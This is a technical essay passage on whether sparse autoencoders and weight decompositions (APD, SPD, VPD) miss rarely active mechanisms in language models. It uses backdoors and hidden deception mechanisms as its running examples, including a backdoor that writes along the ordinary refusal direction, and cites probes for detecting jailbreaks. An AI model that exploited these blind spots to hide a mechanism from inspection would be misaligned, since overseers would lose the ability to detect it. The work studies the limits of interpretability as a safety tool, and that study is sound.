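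Each biography made up about six in ten million training tokens, not far below the share of all 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' largest model. But the biographies contained 1.6 million separate facts, while the poisoned documents taught one simple rule to a much larger model. In Gu and colleagues' explanation, a network with limited capacity does best to use it where it lowers the loss most, and learning the web text lowered the loss more than memorising the biographies. Keeping only a random subset of the biographies, so that each appeared more often, increased the number that the models memorised. The number of examples is therefore a good guide to whether a network will learn a mechanism that needs little capacity, but their frequency matters again when many mechanisms compete for capacity.

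A decomposition can also train on more data than the network it decomposes. A common rule is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, as Souly and colleagues did for half of the models they trained from scratch. By that rule, a model the size of the one that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed would train on about 1.3 billion tokens, a tenth of what their decomposition used. Small models also have less capacity for rare facts. Gu and colleagues found that larger models start memorising the biographies when these make up a smaller share of the data. A decomposition of a small research model may therefore miss few rare mechanisms because the model learned few, which would be weak evidence about how many a decomposition of a much larger model would miss.

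## Why a small share of the loss does not mean a small effect

Omitting a rare mechanism from a decomposition may barely change the loss even if the mechanism has a large effect on the network's outputs. The loss of a standard SAE measures errors in activations, not outputs, and averages them over all tokens. A mechanism can therefore have a small share of the loss because it changes the activations only slightly, because it rarely acts, or both. Calculations below without a named source are illustrative.

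### Three measures of importance

Suppose that a mechanism acts on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and that removing it changes the activation vector there by $\delta$. Its share of the activation error is the amount that its omission adds to the mean squared error, relative to the total variance:

$$S = \frac{p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \delta \rVert^2 \mid \text{active}\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}.$$

The effect on the output is the difference between the network's next-token probabilities with and without the mechanism. A common measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Let $D$ be the mean KL divergence on tokens where the mechanism acts. Removing the mechanism changes nothing on other tokens, so its average effect on the output is

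$$\bar{D} = p\,D.$$

The table compares four invented mechanisms in a network whose activations have a total variance of 100. The last two columns are in nats.

| Mechanism | $p$ | Mean squared size when active | Share of activation error, $S$ | Average effect, $pD$ | Effect where it acts, $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and decisive | $10^{-2}$ | 1 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.05 | 5 |
| Rare and decisive | $10^{-9}$ | 1 | $10^{-11}$ | $5 \times 10^{-9}$ | 5 |
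| Common and slight | 0.5 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Large but without effect | 1 | 20 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The two decisive mechanisms have the same effect when they act, but both averages are ten million times smaller for the rare one. The slight mechanism's average effect is a million times that of the rare one, although its effect when it acts is 500 times smaller. Ranking the four mechanisms by share of activation error puts the one with no effect first.

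### Activation size and effect on the output

A small activation can determine the output if the network is sensitive to its direction. Suppose a model is about to refuse or comply with a request, and its final layer converts the activation vector into a score for each option. The vector has a squared length of 100, and the mechanism contributes a part of length 1, or 1% of the squared length. If that part lies along the direction that separates the two scores, and the final layer multiplies it by 10, the difference between the scores shifts by 10. This can turn a lead of 5 for refusing into a lead of 5 for complying and raise the probability of complying from 0.7% to 99.3%. The KL divergence between the two output distributions is about 5 nats, as for the decisive mechanisms in the table.

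Real networks are much more sensitive to activation changes in some directions than in others. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added random vectors to the activations of language models and measured the change in prediction loss. This change was generally only weakly correlated with the vector's length, and it could vary by as much as three orders of magnitude depending on the vector's direction. In GPT-2, from layer 3 onwards, the loss also changed more steeply along differences between real activation vectors than along random directions. Two reconstruction errors of the same length can therefore have very different effects on the loss.

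A large change in the activations can also have no effect. Each layer of GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the activation vector's entries before using the vector. So adding 5 to all 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 moves the vector by a squared distance of 19,200 but doesn't change the output.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) give a less artificial example in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They found the direction in which GPT-2's activations before layer 10 vary most. At every position except the first, they replaced the component in that direction with the one from an unrelated text. The resulting KL divergence was only 0.01, the lowest among the 30 directions with the most variance. Yet a standard SAE reproduced this component faithfully, and 593 of its latents formed a cluster pointing away from that direction. An SAE trained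 partly on the network's output had only two latents in the same region. The example is somewhat weaker than it appears because the largest activations in this direction occur at the first position, which the experiment left unchanged.

### Use and stakes

None of the three measures accounts for how much people use the network. If a service processes $n$ tokens a day, the mechanism is active $n \times p$ times a day. With $p = 10^{-9}$ and $n = 10^{12}$, that is 1,000 times a day, but an evaluation on ten million tokens would have only a 1% chance of activating it even once.

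The measures also leave out what is at stake. A KL divergence of 5 nats may mean that the network writes "big" instead of "large", or that it writes "safe" instead of "unsafe". If each occurrence causes an average harm $h$, the expected harm per day is

$$n \times p \times h.$$

A thousand odd word choices a day would hardly matter to the service, but a thousand security flaws in its customers' code might matter a great deal. The factor $p$ still applies, but a large $n$ can offset a small $p$, and $h$ has no fixed relation to the loss.

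A mechanism may also be active more or less often in use than in the data. Someone who knows a backdoor's trigger can type it whenever they like, so the trigger's rarity in ordinary text is weak evidence of how often it will occur in use.

### Training a dictionary on the network's output

Several methods try to make a dictionary reflect effects on the output as well as the size of activations. The most direct is the end-to-end SAE of Braun and colleagues. They replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and run the rest of the network as usual. Training then changes only the SAE, so as to minimise

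$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \sum_i f_i(x)\Big],$$

where $y$ and $\hat{y}$ are the output probabilities of the original network and of the network with the SAE inserted, $f_i(x)$ is the activity of latent $i$, and $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty.

Such an SAE might produce the right output by making the later layers compute it in a different way. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random starting points did learn quite different features, and their reconstructions led to much larger errors in later layers than those of standard SAEs. Braun and colleagues therefore tested a second version that also penalises errors in the activations of later layers:

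$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\rVert^2.$$

Here $l$ is the layer with the SAE, $L$ is the number of layers, $\beta$ is a constant, and $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ are the activations of layer $k$ without and with the SAE inserted.

SAEs of all three types had 46,080 latents each and were trained on about 410 million tokens. The comparison used SAEs that worsened GPT-2's predictions by similar amounts.

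| SAE at layer 6 | Latents active per token | Latents alive | Rise in prediction loss | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 4 h 45 min |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 11 h 20 min |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 11 h 24 min |

With the same number of latents active, both new types raised the prediction loss by less than 45% as much as the standard SAE did. Training the standard SAE on twice the data or giving it a larger dictionary did not noticeably reduce this difference.

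At layer 10, the end-to-end SAE's reconstructions averaged 15% of the original length at positions after the first, compared with 91% for the standard SAE. The two SAEs raised the prediction loss by similar amounts, 0.131 and 0.122 respectively. GPT-2 rescales the activation vector before each layer uses it, so even a very large error in length can have little effect on the loss.

The end-to-end loss accounts for the size of the effect, but it is still an average over tokens. Braun and colleagues likewise define a functionally important feature as one that matters for explaining behaviour "on the training distribution". Omitting a mechanism adds $pD$ to the loss, which is $5 \times 10^{-9}$ nats for the rare, decisive mechanism in the table above. If the SAE's mean KL divergence is about 0.14 nats, that is an increase of 4 parts in 100 million. For a standard SAE with a mean squared error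 of 20, omitting the same mechanism increases the error by 5 parts in 100 billion. Training on the output therefore gives this mechanism about 700 times as much weight as standard training does, but a mechanism with the same effect and $p = 10^{-2}$ still gets ten million times as much weight as this one.

Braun and colleagues also count it as an improvement if an SAE explains the same performance with fewer alive latents. This makes sense when the aim is a short description, but it doesn't favour a complete one. A latent had to fire within 500,000 tokens to qualify as alive, so their count would leave out many working detectors of rare features.

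### Using gradients to choose latents

Olmo and colleagues keep the usual reconstruction loss and change which latents the SAE may use. Instead of the $K$ most active latents on each token, as in a TopK SAE, their gradient SAE keeps the $K$ with the highest values of

$$f_i\,\Big(1 + \beta\,\big|\,d_i \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(x)\big|\Big),$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's direction and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the network's prediction loss. The gradient term measures how steeply that loss changes along the latent's direction. Latents in influential directions therefore win places more often, and since only the chosen latents receive training updates, the dictionary shifts towards those directions.

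Olmo and colleagues trained these SAEs on about 14 million tokens of GPT-2's activations. With 32 latents active per token, 34% of the gradient SAE's latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for end-to-end SAEs. The gradient SAE's reconstructions were about as accurate as those of TopK SAEs and damaged the network's predictions slightly less. Adding the direction of one of its latents to the activations raised the probability of the latent's associated tokens, on average, over five times as much as adding a TopK latent's direction did.

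The median latent in the gradient SAE fired on 0.24% of tokens, compared with 0.43% for TopK and 1.10% for end-to-end SAEs. The gradient SAE's latents therefore tend to be more specific, but its median latent still fired 2,400 times as often as a feature with $p = 10^{-6}$ would, and such a feature would have occurred only about 14 times in the training data.

Attribution-guided distillation uses gradients to identify a core of latents worth keeping. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a Matryoshka SAE, scored its most general latents, kept the best ones and started again. The training loss in each cycle is

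$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}(x)\Big],$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the core and the first $m$ other latents, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is a standard auxiliary loss with weight $\alpha$. After each cycle, a latent's score is

$$A_i = \mathrm{Quantile}_{0.99}\Big(f_i\,\big|\,\bar{d}_i \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(x)\big|\Big),$$

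taken over a sample of tokens, with $\bar{d}_i$ the latent's direction scaled to length 1. The next core is the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score. Only the directions in which these latents read the activations carry over, and the rest of the SAE starts afresh.

Martin-Linares and Ling ran seven cycles on Gemma-2-2B, with 500 million tokens and about 65,000 latents, and obtained a core of 197 latents. A new SAE trained with this core kept using it throughout training, whereas an SAE with a random core of the same size almost stopped using it. The new SAEs matched or beat ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench scores, especially feature absorption. But when few latents could be active, written descriptions of the latents became much less accurate.

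The scoring rule is worse for rare latents than an average would be. If a latent is inactive on more than 99% of the sampled tokens, its 99th-percentile score is zero, however large its effect on the other tokens. Martin-Linares and Ling chose a high quantile because it is less sensitive to single outliers than a maximum. That suits their aim of finding a small set of reusable general features, and latents outside the core might still represent rare features. But a latent active on one token in a million could score above zero only if the quantile were above 0.999999.

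Gradients can also underestimate the effect of a decisive mechanism. In the example of refusing or complying, suppose that the next token in the text is the one the mechanism makes more likely. The network gives it a probability of 99.3%, so the slope of the prediction loss with respect to the difference in scores is 0.0067. Removing the mechanism shifts that difference by 10, so multiplying the slope by the shift predicts that the loss will increase by 0.067 nats. The actual increase is 5 nats, about 75 times more. Olmo and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, that a network may be insensitive to small changes around an activation but sensitive to larger ones.

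### Changing how the loss averages over tokens

To reduce the influence of $p$, the objective has to give more weight to tokens with large errors. The simplest way is to use a tail average, which is the mean loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of tokens with the highest loss. If all the tokens where a mechanism is active fall in that fraction, omitting the mechanism adds $pD/\alpha$ to the objective instead of $pD$.

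A tilted loss gives more weight to larger errors without a cut-off. With $\ell(x)$ for the loss on one token, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \frac{1}{t}\,\ln \mathbb{E}_x\big[e^{\,t\,\ell(x)}\big].$$

As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary mean, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss on any token. If a missing mechanism causes a loss $D$ where it acts and other tokens have no loss, it makes a substantial difference once $p\,e^{tD}$ reaches about 1, or

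$$t \approx \frac{\ln(1/p)}{D}.$$

For $p = 10^{-9}$ and $D = 5$, that is about 4.1. The table shows how much omitting this mechanism would add to each objective, again assuming no loss elsewhere.

| Objective | Increase from the omission, in nats |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 0.000000005 |
| Mean of the worst 0.1% of tokens | 0.000005 |
| Tilted loss, $t = 4.1$ | 0.17 |
| Worst token | 5 |

These objectives are noisier than an ordinary mean because they depend on fewer tokens. In a batch of 32,768 tokens, a tail average over the worst 0.1% uses only 33. Batch estimates of the tilted loss in the example are also too low on average. They would typically be zero for about 30,500 batches in a row, then about 2.5 nats for one batch. Their average is less than 0.0001 nats, far below the true value of 0.17. Estimating the expectation inside the logarithm to within 10% would take about 25 billion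 tokens. A mechanism that doesn't occur in the data adds nothing to any of these objectives, even the worst case over that data.

They are also sensitive to outliers. Suppose an equally rare kind of input causes a loss of 7 nats instead of 5. With $t = 4.1$, each such token has about 4,000 times the weight of one where the missing mechanism acts. If the dictionary badly reconstructs enough strange inputs, such as corrupted files or random strings, training will concentrate on them. A tail average, by contrast, gives the mechanism no weight if the worst 0.1% of tokens all have losses above 5 nats, because the mechanism then falls outside the tail.

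Using these objectives with an end-to-end SAE would help somewhat with outliers. The SAE is trained to match the network's own probabilities rather than the actual next word, so unpredictable text doesn't automatically cause a large loss. A large loss would mean the reconstruction had changed the network's behaviour. But a dictionary of limited size can't correct every such change, and including more rare features would make it represent common ones less accurately.

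Another approach keeps the average loss and changes the optimiser. The training rule in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* compensates for the slow learning of rare features. It improved the detection of these features on artificial data, and its advantage over the SAEs in the comparison grew as superposition increased. Such a rule can help a dictionary learn rare features that it has room for, but it doesn't change how much each feature contributes to the average loss. Specialised SAEs are instead trained on a narrower kind of text.

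### Better scores and usefulness

Tests on probing suggest that a lower loss does not always mean a more useful dictionary, which is one reason the distinction between these measures matters in practice. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a chosen concept from a network's activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes built on SAE latents with ordinary probes on 113 classification datasets. The SAE probes gave no consistent advantage, even when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled.

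In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the paper, Kantamneni and Engels note that newer SAE designs had improved both reconstruction and the network's prediction loss at a given sparsity. Any improvement in probing was marginal and not statistically significant, so even a score based on the network's output did not predict usefulness on this task.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on unfamiliar datasets and new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Linear probes on the original activations were almost perfect, but those on the SAE's reconstructions did significantly worse on the unfamiliar data, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The team now recommends putting much less effort into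 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

In a comment on the team's findings, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objects that probes restricted to a few latents are a poor test of whether an SAE is complete, because even with a perfect dictionary such probes might not generalise much better than ordinary ones. This is a fair objection to the comparisons that used a few latents, but it applies less to the probes on reconstructions, which could use the whole rebuilt vector. None of these tests isolates rare features, so they are evidence about what reconstruction error leaves out in general, not about the effect of $p$.

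### When leaving out rare mechanisms is right

For some purposes, an average over typical data is the correct measure. A description of a network's usual behaviour should be short, and including a rare mechanism may add more length than it saves.

Suppose that describing a mechanism takes two vectors of 768 numbers at 8 bits each, or about 12,300 bits. If the description omits the mechanism, recording the network's output takes about 7 extra bits (5 nats) each time the mechanism acts. Including it therefore shortens the total only after about 1,700 occurrences, which takes 1.7 trillion tokens at $p = 10^{-9}$. For a corpus of ten billion tokens, including the mechanism would save about 70 bits but add 12,300, so the best compression leaves it out.

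Smith and colleagues explored weighting each latent's interpretability score by how often the latent fires. Researchers often judge a dictionary by the average interpretability of randomly chosen latents, which hardly penalises a dictionary in which a few very active latents have no clear meaning, even though those latents affect a large share of the text. Smith and colleagues also argue that a decent approximation may be good enough for several important goals, including debugging mysterious failures and detecting deception. Marks similarly doubts that exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability is worth much more than a vague, approximate kind. He estimates that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from discovering problems nobody anticipated.

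An approximation can be good enough for detecting deception if the deception depends on computation that is active in the data researchers examine, but it may omit the mechanism behind the deception if that mechanism is almost never active there. The compression argument doesn't cover this case, because it gives each of the 7 bits equal weight, whether the output is a misspelt word or a security flaw. The argument also depends on the amount of use. The service in the earlier example would pass 1,700 occurrences within two days.

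## Whether decomposing the weights avoids the problem

An SAE can leave out a feature with little increase in its training loss, because the training allows some reconstruction error. Parameter decomposition, by contrast, requires the parts to add up to the network's actual weights, so a rare mechanism's weights must be somewhere in the decomposition even if no training text activates the mechanism. But this doesn't guarantee that those weights form a separate part. Calculations below without a named source are illustrative.

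### From APD to VPD

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun and colleagues proposed three properties that later versions of the method kept: the parts should sum to the original weights, each input should need as few parts as possible, and each part should be simple. They defined the second property by the network's behaviour "on its training distribution", so the result depended on data from the start. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output, keeps a fixed number of top-ranked parts, and trains these to reproduce the output on their own.

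*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), which introduced rank-one subcomponents, replaced the fixed number with a learned causal importance. If a subcomponent has causal importance $g$ on some input, SPD multiplies it by a random number between $g$ and 1, called a mask, and trains the masked network to reproduce the original network's output. The output should therefore stay the same whether a subcomponent with importance 0 is fully present, partly present or absent.

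SPD worked very well on toy networks with known mechanisms. One of these networks represents five features in two dimensions, and SPD had 20 subcomponents for its first matrix. Five matched the true mechanisms almost exactly, and the other 15 shrank to a negligible size. But every mechanism in these toy networks is regularly active in the data, so the results don't test whether SPD can find rarely active ones.

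In another toy network, fitting the weights didn't determine how to divide them into parts. APD divided the output matrix into 100 parts, roughly one per input feature. SPD divided the same matrix into 50 subcomponents that seem to act together as a single mechanism. The SPD paper attributes APD's result to a poor choice of how many parts to keep active, which is a setting of the method and not a property of the weights.

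Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), a refinement by Bushnaq and colleagues, adds a search for the most damaging masks and a penalty on how often each subcomponent is important. The subcomponents and the delta component together sum exactly to the original weights.

### Which losses depend on data

VPD minimises a weighted sum of five losses.

| Loss | What it penalises | Weight | Depends on data |
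|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | 0.5 | Yes |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging masks found | 0.5 | Yes |
| Importance minimality | High causal importance | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | Yes |
| Frequency minimality | High importance on many tokens | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | Yes |
| Delta penalty | Mean squared entry of the delta components | $10^7$ | No |

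The one loss that doesn't depend on data has by far the largest coefficient. At the end of training, the mean squared entry was $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$, so this loss contributed 24.0 of the total loss of 24.62.

This puts strong pressure on VPD to move even an unused mechanism out of the delta component. The length of a piece of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The decomposed matrices have 28.3 million entries, so leaving a rank-one mechanism of length 1 in the delta component adds about 0.35 to the total. If this mechanism acts once in a billion tokens and removing it on that token changes the output by 5 nats, failing to reproduce its behaviour adds only about $5 \times 10^{-9}$.

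However, the delta penalty depends only on the sum of the subcomponents, so it is the same for any two sets with the same sum. Only the four losses that depend on data can favour one set over the other.

### Why the data may not identify the mechanism

Suppose that a weight matrix contains two mechanisms,

$$W = u_1 v_1^\top + u_2 v_2^\top,$$

and that the second never acts on the data because its reading direction is orthogonal to every activation vector there: $v_2 \cdot x = 0$. For any number $c$,

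$$u_1 (v_1 + c\,v_2)^\top + (u_2 - c\,u_1)\, v_2^\top = W,$$

since the two terms containing $c$ cancel.

On the data, the first part outputs $u_1(v_1 \cdot x)$ and the second outputs zero, whatever the value of $c$. Multiplying the parts by masks doesn't make their outputs depend on $c$. The causal importances can also stay the same, and the delta component is zero for every $c$. Each of the five losses therefore has the same value for every $c$, and more data of the same kind would not change this.

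The value of $c$ matters once an input activates the second mechanism. For example, if $u_1 = (1, 0)$, $u_2 = (0, 1)$ and $c = 3$, the matrix maps an input with $v_1 \cdot x = 0$ and $v_2 \cdot x = 1$ to $(0, 1)$. The first part contributes $(3, 0)$ and the second contributes $(-3, 1)$. A researcher looking at the second part would think it mainly suppresses the output of the first. Deleting the second part to remove the rare mechanism would leave an output of $(3, 0)$ instead of $(0, 0)$.

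A live subcomponent can also absorb the rare mechanism. If both mechanisms write in the same direction, so that $u_2 = k\,u_1$, then choosing $c = k$ makes the second part zero, and the remaining part, $u_1(v_1 + k\,v_2)^\top$, contains both mechanisms. This could happen if a backdoor makes a model refuse requests by writing in the same direction as its ordinary refusal mechanism.

The weights of an unseen mechanism can therefore end up in the delta component, in subcomponents that researchers count as dead, or in live subcomponents that also do something else.

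Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example of components that sum exactly to a network's weights without describing how it works. Each training input could have its own invented component that reproduces the network's output on that input alone. One further component, never important, would contain the difference between the network's weights and the sum of the invented components. This decomposition would reproduce the network's output on every training input, but only as a lookup table. VPD's masks exclude it because switching on unimportant components would disrupt the outputs, but this check covers only the training inputs.

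### What ordinary data can still settle

The proof assumes the rare mechanism's reading direction is exactly orthogonal to the data. In a network with superposition, common activations probably overlap slightly with that direction, so $v_2 \cdot x$ equals some small nonzero number $\epsilon$. Ordinary data then provide some information about $c$.

Removing the second part now causes an error of $\epsilon(u_2 - c\,u_1)$. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ have length 1, the squared error is

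$$\epsilon^2\big(1 - 2c\,(u_1 \cdot u_2) + c^2\big),$$

which is smallest at $c = u_1 \cdot u_2$. If the two mechanisms write in perpendicular directions, this gives $c = 0$, the correct answer. If their directions overlap, the live part absorbs the overlap.

This is an advantage over waiting for the mechanism to activate, because the small errors occur on ordinary tokens, so the mechanism's rarity does not weaken their effect on training.

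The same errors may not separate one rare mechanism from another, though. Two mechanisms that never act on the data can be written as

$$u_2 v_2^\top + u_3 v_3^\top = \tfrac{1}{2}(u_2 + u_3)(v_2 + v_3)^\top + \tfrac{1}{2}(u_2 - u_3)(v_2 - v_3)^\top.$$

Each part on the right is a mixture of both mechanisms. Suppose all four vectors have length 1, the two reading directions are perpendicular to each other, the two writing directions are too, and both mechanisms pick up equally strong, uncorrelated interference. Random masks then cause the same average squared error for the mixtures as for the true mechanisms. So ordinary data could help separate rare mechanisms from common ones but leave the rare ones mixed with each other.

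### Evidence from real decompositions

This ambiguity arises in practice when the data are narrow. Vigouroux and Sharkey ran SPD on a toy network with five input features but supplied only one of them. The subcomponents were correct for that feature and arbitrary for the other four. Many dead subcomponents had non-zero weights for the missing features.

They found the same problem in a 12-block language model when they decomposed it using only the lines "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The subcomponents reproduced the model's completions of those lines, but removing them strongly affected the model's output on other text. Their targeted method, which also trains on general text, largely solved this.

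Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, observed a related problem when they decomposed GPT-2 using two sentences, one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant and one about the golfer Tiger Woods. With so little data, the decomposition could create new computation in components that were unused on those sentences. This often happened in the last layer, where a few subcomponents can write the right answer directly. To discourage it, they replaced only some of the layers at a time. They note that more data would reduce the problem, because the new computation would cause errors on other examples.

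The final decomposition had 96 active subcomponents, including two specific to Kobe Bryant's name and one to Tiger Woods's. Suppressing these directions in the original GPT-2 made it much less likely to name the correct sport and had little effect on unrelated facts. A decomposition can therefore still show how the model processes the data used to train the decomposition, even if the rest of the weights are poorly organised.

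Even with broad data, different runs produce different subcomponents. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that when full decompositions of the same model start from different random values, the best-matching subcomponents have average cosine similarities of only about 0.5. These differences can have causes other than rarity. For instance, a mechanism of higher rank needs several subcomponents, and different runs can split it differently because only the sum has to be correct.

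### The VPD experiment

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 matrices of a language model, which contain 28 million of its 67 million parameters. They left out the embedding and unembedding matrices, which convert tokens to vectors and back, so the decomposition doesn't cover any part of a mechanism that is in those matrices.

The model was trained on about 52 billion tokens and its decomposition on a quarter as many, according to their training settings. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter suggests only 1.3 billion for the model. The model could therefore have learned mechanisms that were active too rarely in the decomposition's training data for the decomposition to capture.

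They measured how well the subcomponents predict text under different masks, without the delta components. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Version of the model | Prediction loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents fully present | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
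| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Causal importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With all subcomponents present, the average loss is 0.01 nats above the original. This increase is small, but the delta components could still contain many rare mechanisms. If removing a mechanism raises the loss by 5 nats on one token in a billion, two million such mechanisms would together account for 0.01 nats. Keeping only the subcomponents with importance above 0, about 205 per token, makes the increase 23 times as large.

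The decomposition is much less reliable under adversarial masks. After 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 nats. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. Giving all 50,277 tokens equal probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8 nats. Masking some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore move the output further from the original than uniform guessing would, even on ordinary text.

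### What the alive cutoff leaves out

Bushnaq and colleagues used a cutoff of $10^{-6}$ in mean causal importance to decide which subcomponents were alive, and counted 9,972 of 38,912. A subcomponent with importance 1 on one token in ten million and 0 elsewhere has a mean of $10^{-7}$, so it would count as dead even if it captured a mechanism perfectly.

VPD could plausibly learn such a subcomponent. At that frequency, the mechanism would act about 1,300 times during the decomposition, more than the 900 occurrences estimated earlier as necessary to learn a direction. The subcomponent would remain in the decomposition, but a researcher who studied only the live subcomponents would miss it.

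Bushnaq and colleagues say that mean importances usually fall sharply between live and dead subcomponents, so the count may not be very sensitive to the exact cutoff. They prefer this measure to counting how often a subcomponent fires at all, because many of the tiny firings are meaningless. But the mean depends on the sample. In a batch of 32,768 tokens, a perfect detector with $p = 10^{-7}$ would have a 99.7% chance of never acting. If it acted once, its mean importance would be $3 \times 10^{-5}$, well above the cutoff.

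Making the decomposition larger did not increase the number of live subcomponents, meaning those active at least once per million tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues trained versions with between half and four times as many subcomponents as the main one. Every version had 6,500 to 7,000 live subcomponents, with about the same sparsity and reconstruction. In contrast, the transcoders they trained for comparison used more latents whenever more were available.

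This suggests that VPD largely avoids the shortage of parts that limits an SAE, but it doesn't show that the decomposition is complete. The model may have few other mechanisms, the data may activate the others too rarely for VPD to find them, or the cutoff may exclude subcomponents that represent them.

### Why the frequency penalty favours separate rare parts

VPD's importance penalty does not favor splitting a subcomponent that combines two mechanisms acting on different tokens. The combined subcomponent is important whenever either mechanism acts, so splitting it leaves the total importance unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such merging in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to have two unrelated roles depending on whether its input was positive or negative.

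The frequency penalty grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a subcomponent is important. If importance is always 0 or 1 and a subcomponent is important on $s$ tokens in a batch, its contribution is proportional to

$$s \log_2(1 + s).$$

Suppose a common mechanism acts on 1,023 tokens in the batch and a rare one acts on one other token. A combined subcomponent contributes $1{,}024 \times \log_2 1{,}025$, or about 10,241. Separate subcomponents contribute 10,230 and 1. Splitting off the rare mechanism therefore saves about 10 for its single use. Splitting the same combined subcomponent into two that each act on 512 tokens saves about 1,023, or one per use.

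The penalty therefore favours separating rare mechanisms, but only when they act. A mechanism with $p = 10^{-9}$ is absent from nearly all batches, and the penalty on those batches is the same whether or not it has its own subcomponent. If the mechanism never acts, separating it has no benefit.

### Why adversarial masks don't reveal unseen mechanisms

Random masks can miss damaging combinations of ablations, so VPD also searches for masks that change the output as much as possible. Let $W'(x, r)$ be the masked weights on input $x$, where $r$ is a list of numbers from 0 to 1 that determines where each mask falls within its permitted range. In simplified form, the adversarial loss is

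$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \max_r\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x \mid W),\, f(x \mid W'(x, r))\big)\Big].$$

The maximum is over the masks, but the inputs are still ordinary training text. In the example with $v_2 \cdot x = 0$, removing the rare mechanism changes nothing on any of those inputs, so the most damaging mask is no more informative than a random one.

Bushnaq and colleagues also deliberately limit the search. Unused mechanisms in superposition produce small amounts of interference that mostly cancel out. An unrestricted search could remove only the negative contributions and so change the output of a good decomposition. When they evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the search use the same $r$ for every text in a batch, so that it finds systematic faults. If a rare input and many common ones would require different values of $r$, the common ones have more influence.

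The training procedure keeps values of $r$ from one batch to the next and updates them three times per batch, but these updates also come mostly from common activity. Adversarial training is still worthwhile, because without it the search could find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random, even when the average over random masks looked good. It provides strong evidence about how parts combine on familiar inputs, but very little about inputs missing from the training data.

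### Whether leftover weight is a warning sign

Missed mechanisms may not show up as leftover weight. The final delta penalty implies that a typical entry in the delta components is about 0.0015. If the original weights are typically around 0.04, the delta component contains about 0.15% of a matrix's squared length, which is roughly the share of one average direction in a matrix with 768 independent directions.

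One intact mechanism and thousands of small errors can give the same total. Singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular rank-one pieces, would distinguish them better. In a 768-by-3,072 matrix of random entries of size 0.0015, the largest piece has a length of about 0.13, so a mechanism of length 1 would stand out. But the delta penalty pushes VPD to move such pieces into subcomponents, so finding none would be only weak evidence that no mechanism is missing.

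In this experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues allowed only 512 subcomponents for each 768-by-768 query and key matrix (the matrices that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to). If such a matrix has full rank, the subcomponents can't reproduce it exactly, and the delta component, which holds the leftover weight, must have a rank of at least 256.

Dead subcomponents contain leftover weight too. In one query matrix, only 15 of the 512 subcomponents were alive. Their sum has rank 15 at most, so if the original matrix has full rank, the dead subcomponents and the delta component must supply the other 753 dimensions. In the toy networks, the surplus subcomponents shrank almost to nothing, so a large dead subcomponent would be suspicious there, but it may be normal in this language model.

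Much of this unused weight may be left over from the random values the network had before training. With the settings Bushnaq and colleagues report, weight decay alone would shrink an unused weight to about a fifth of its starting value, assuming the optimiser applied the decay directly to the weights. The remaining fifth would still be in the matrix, but it would not be a learned mechanism.

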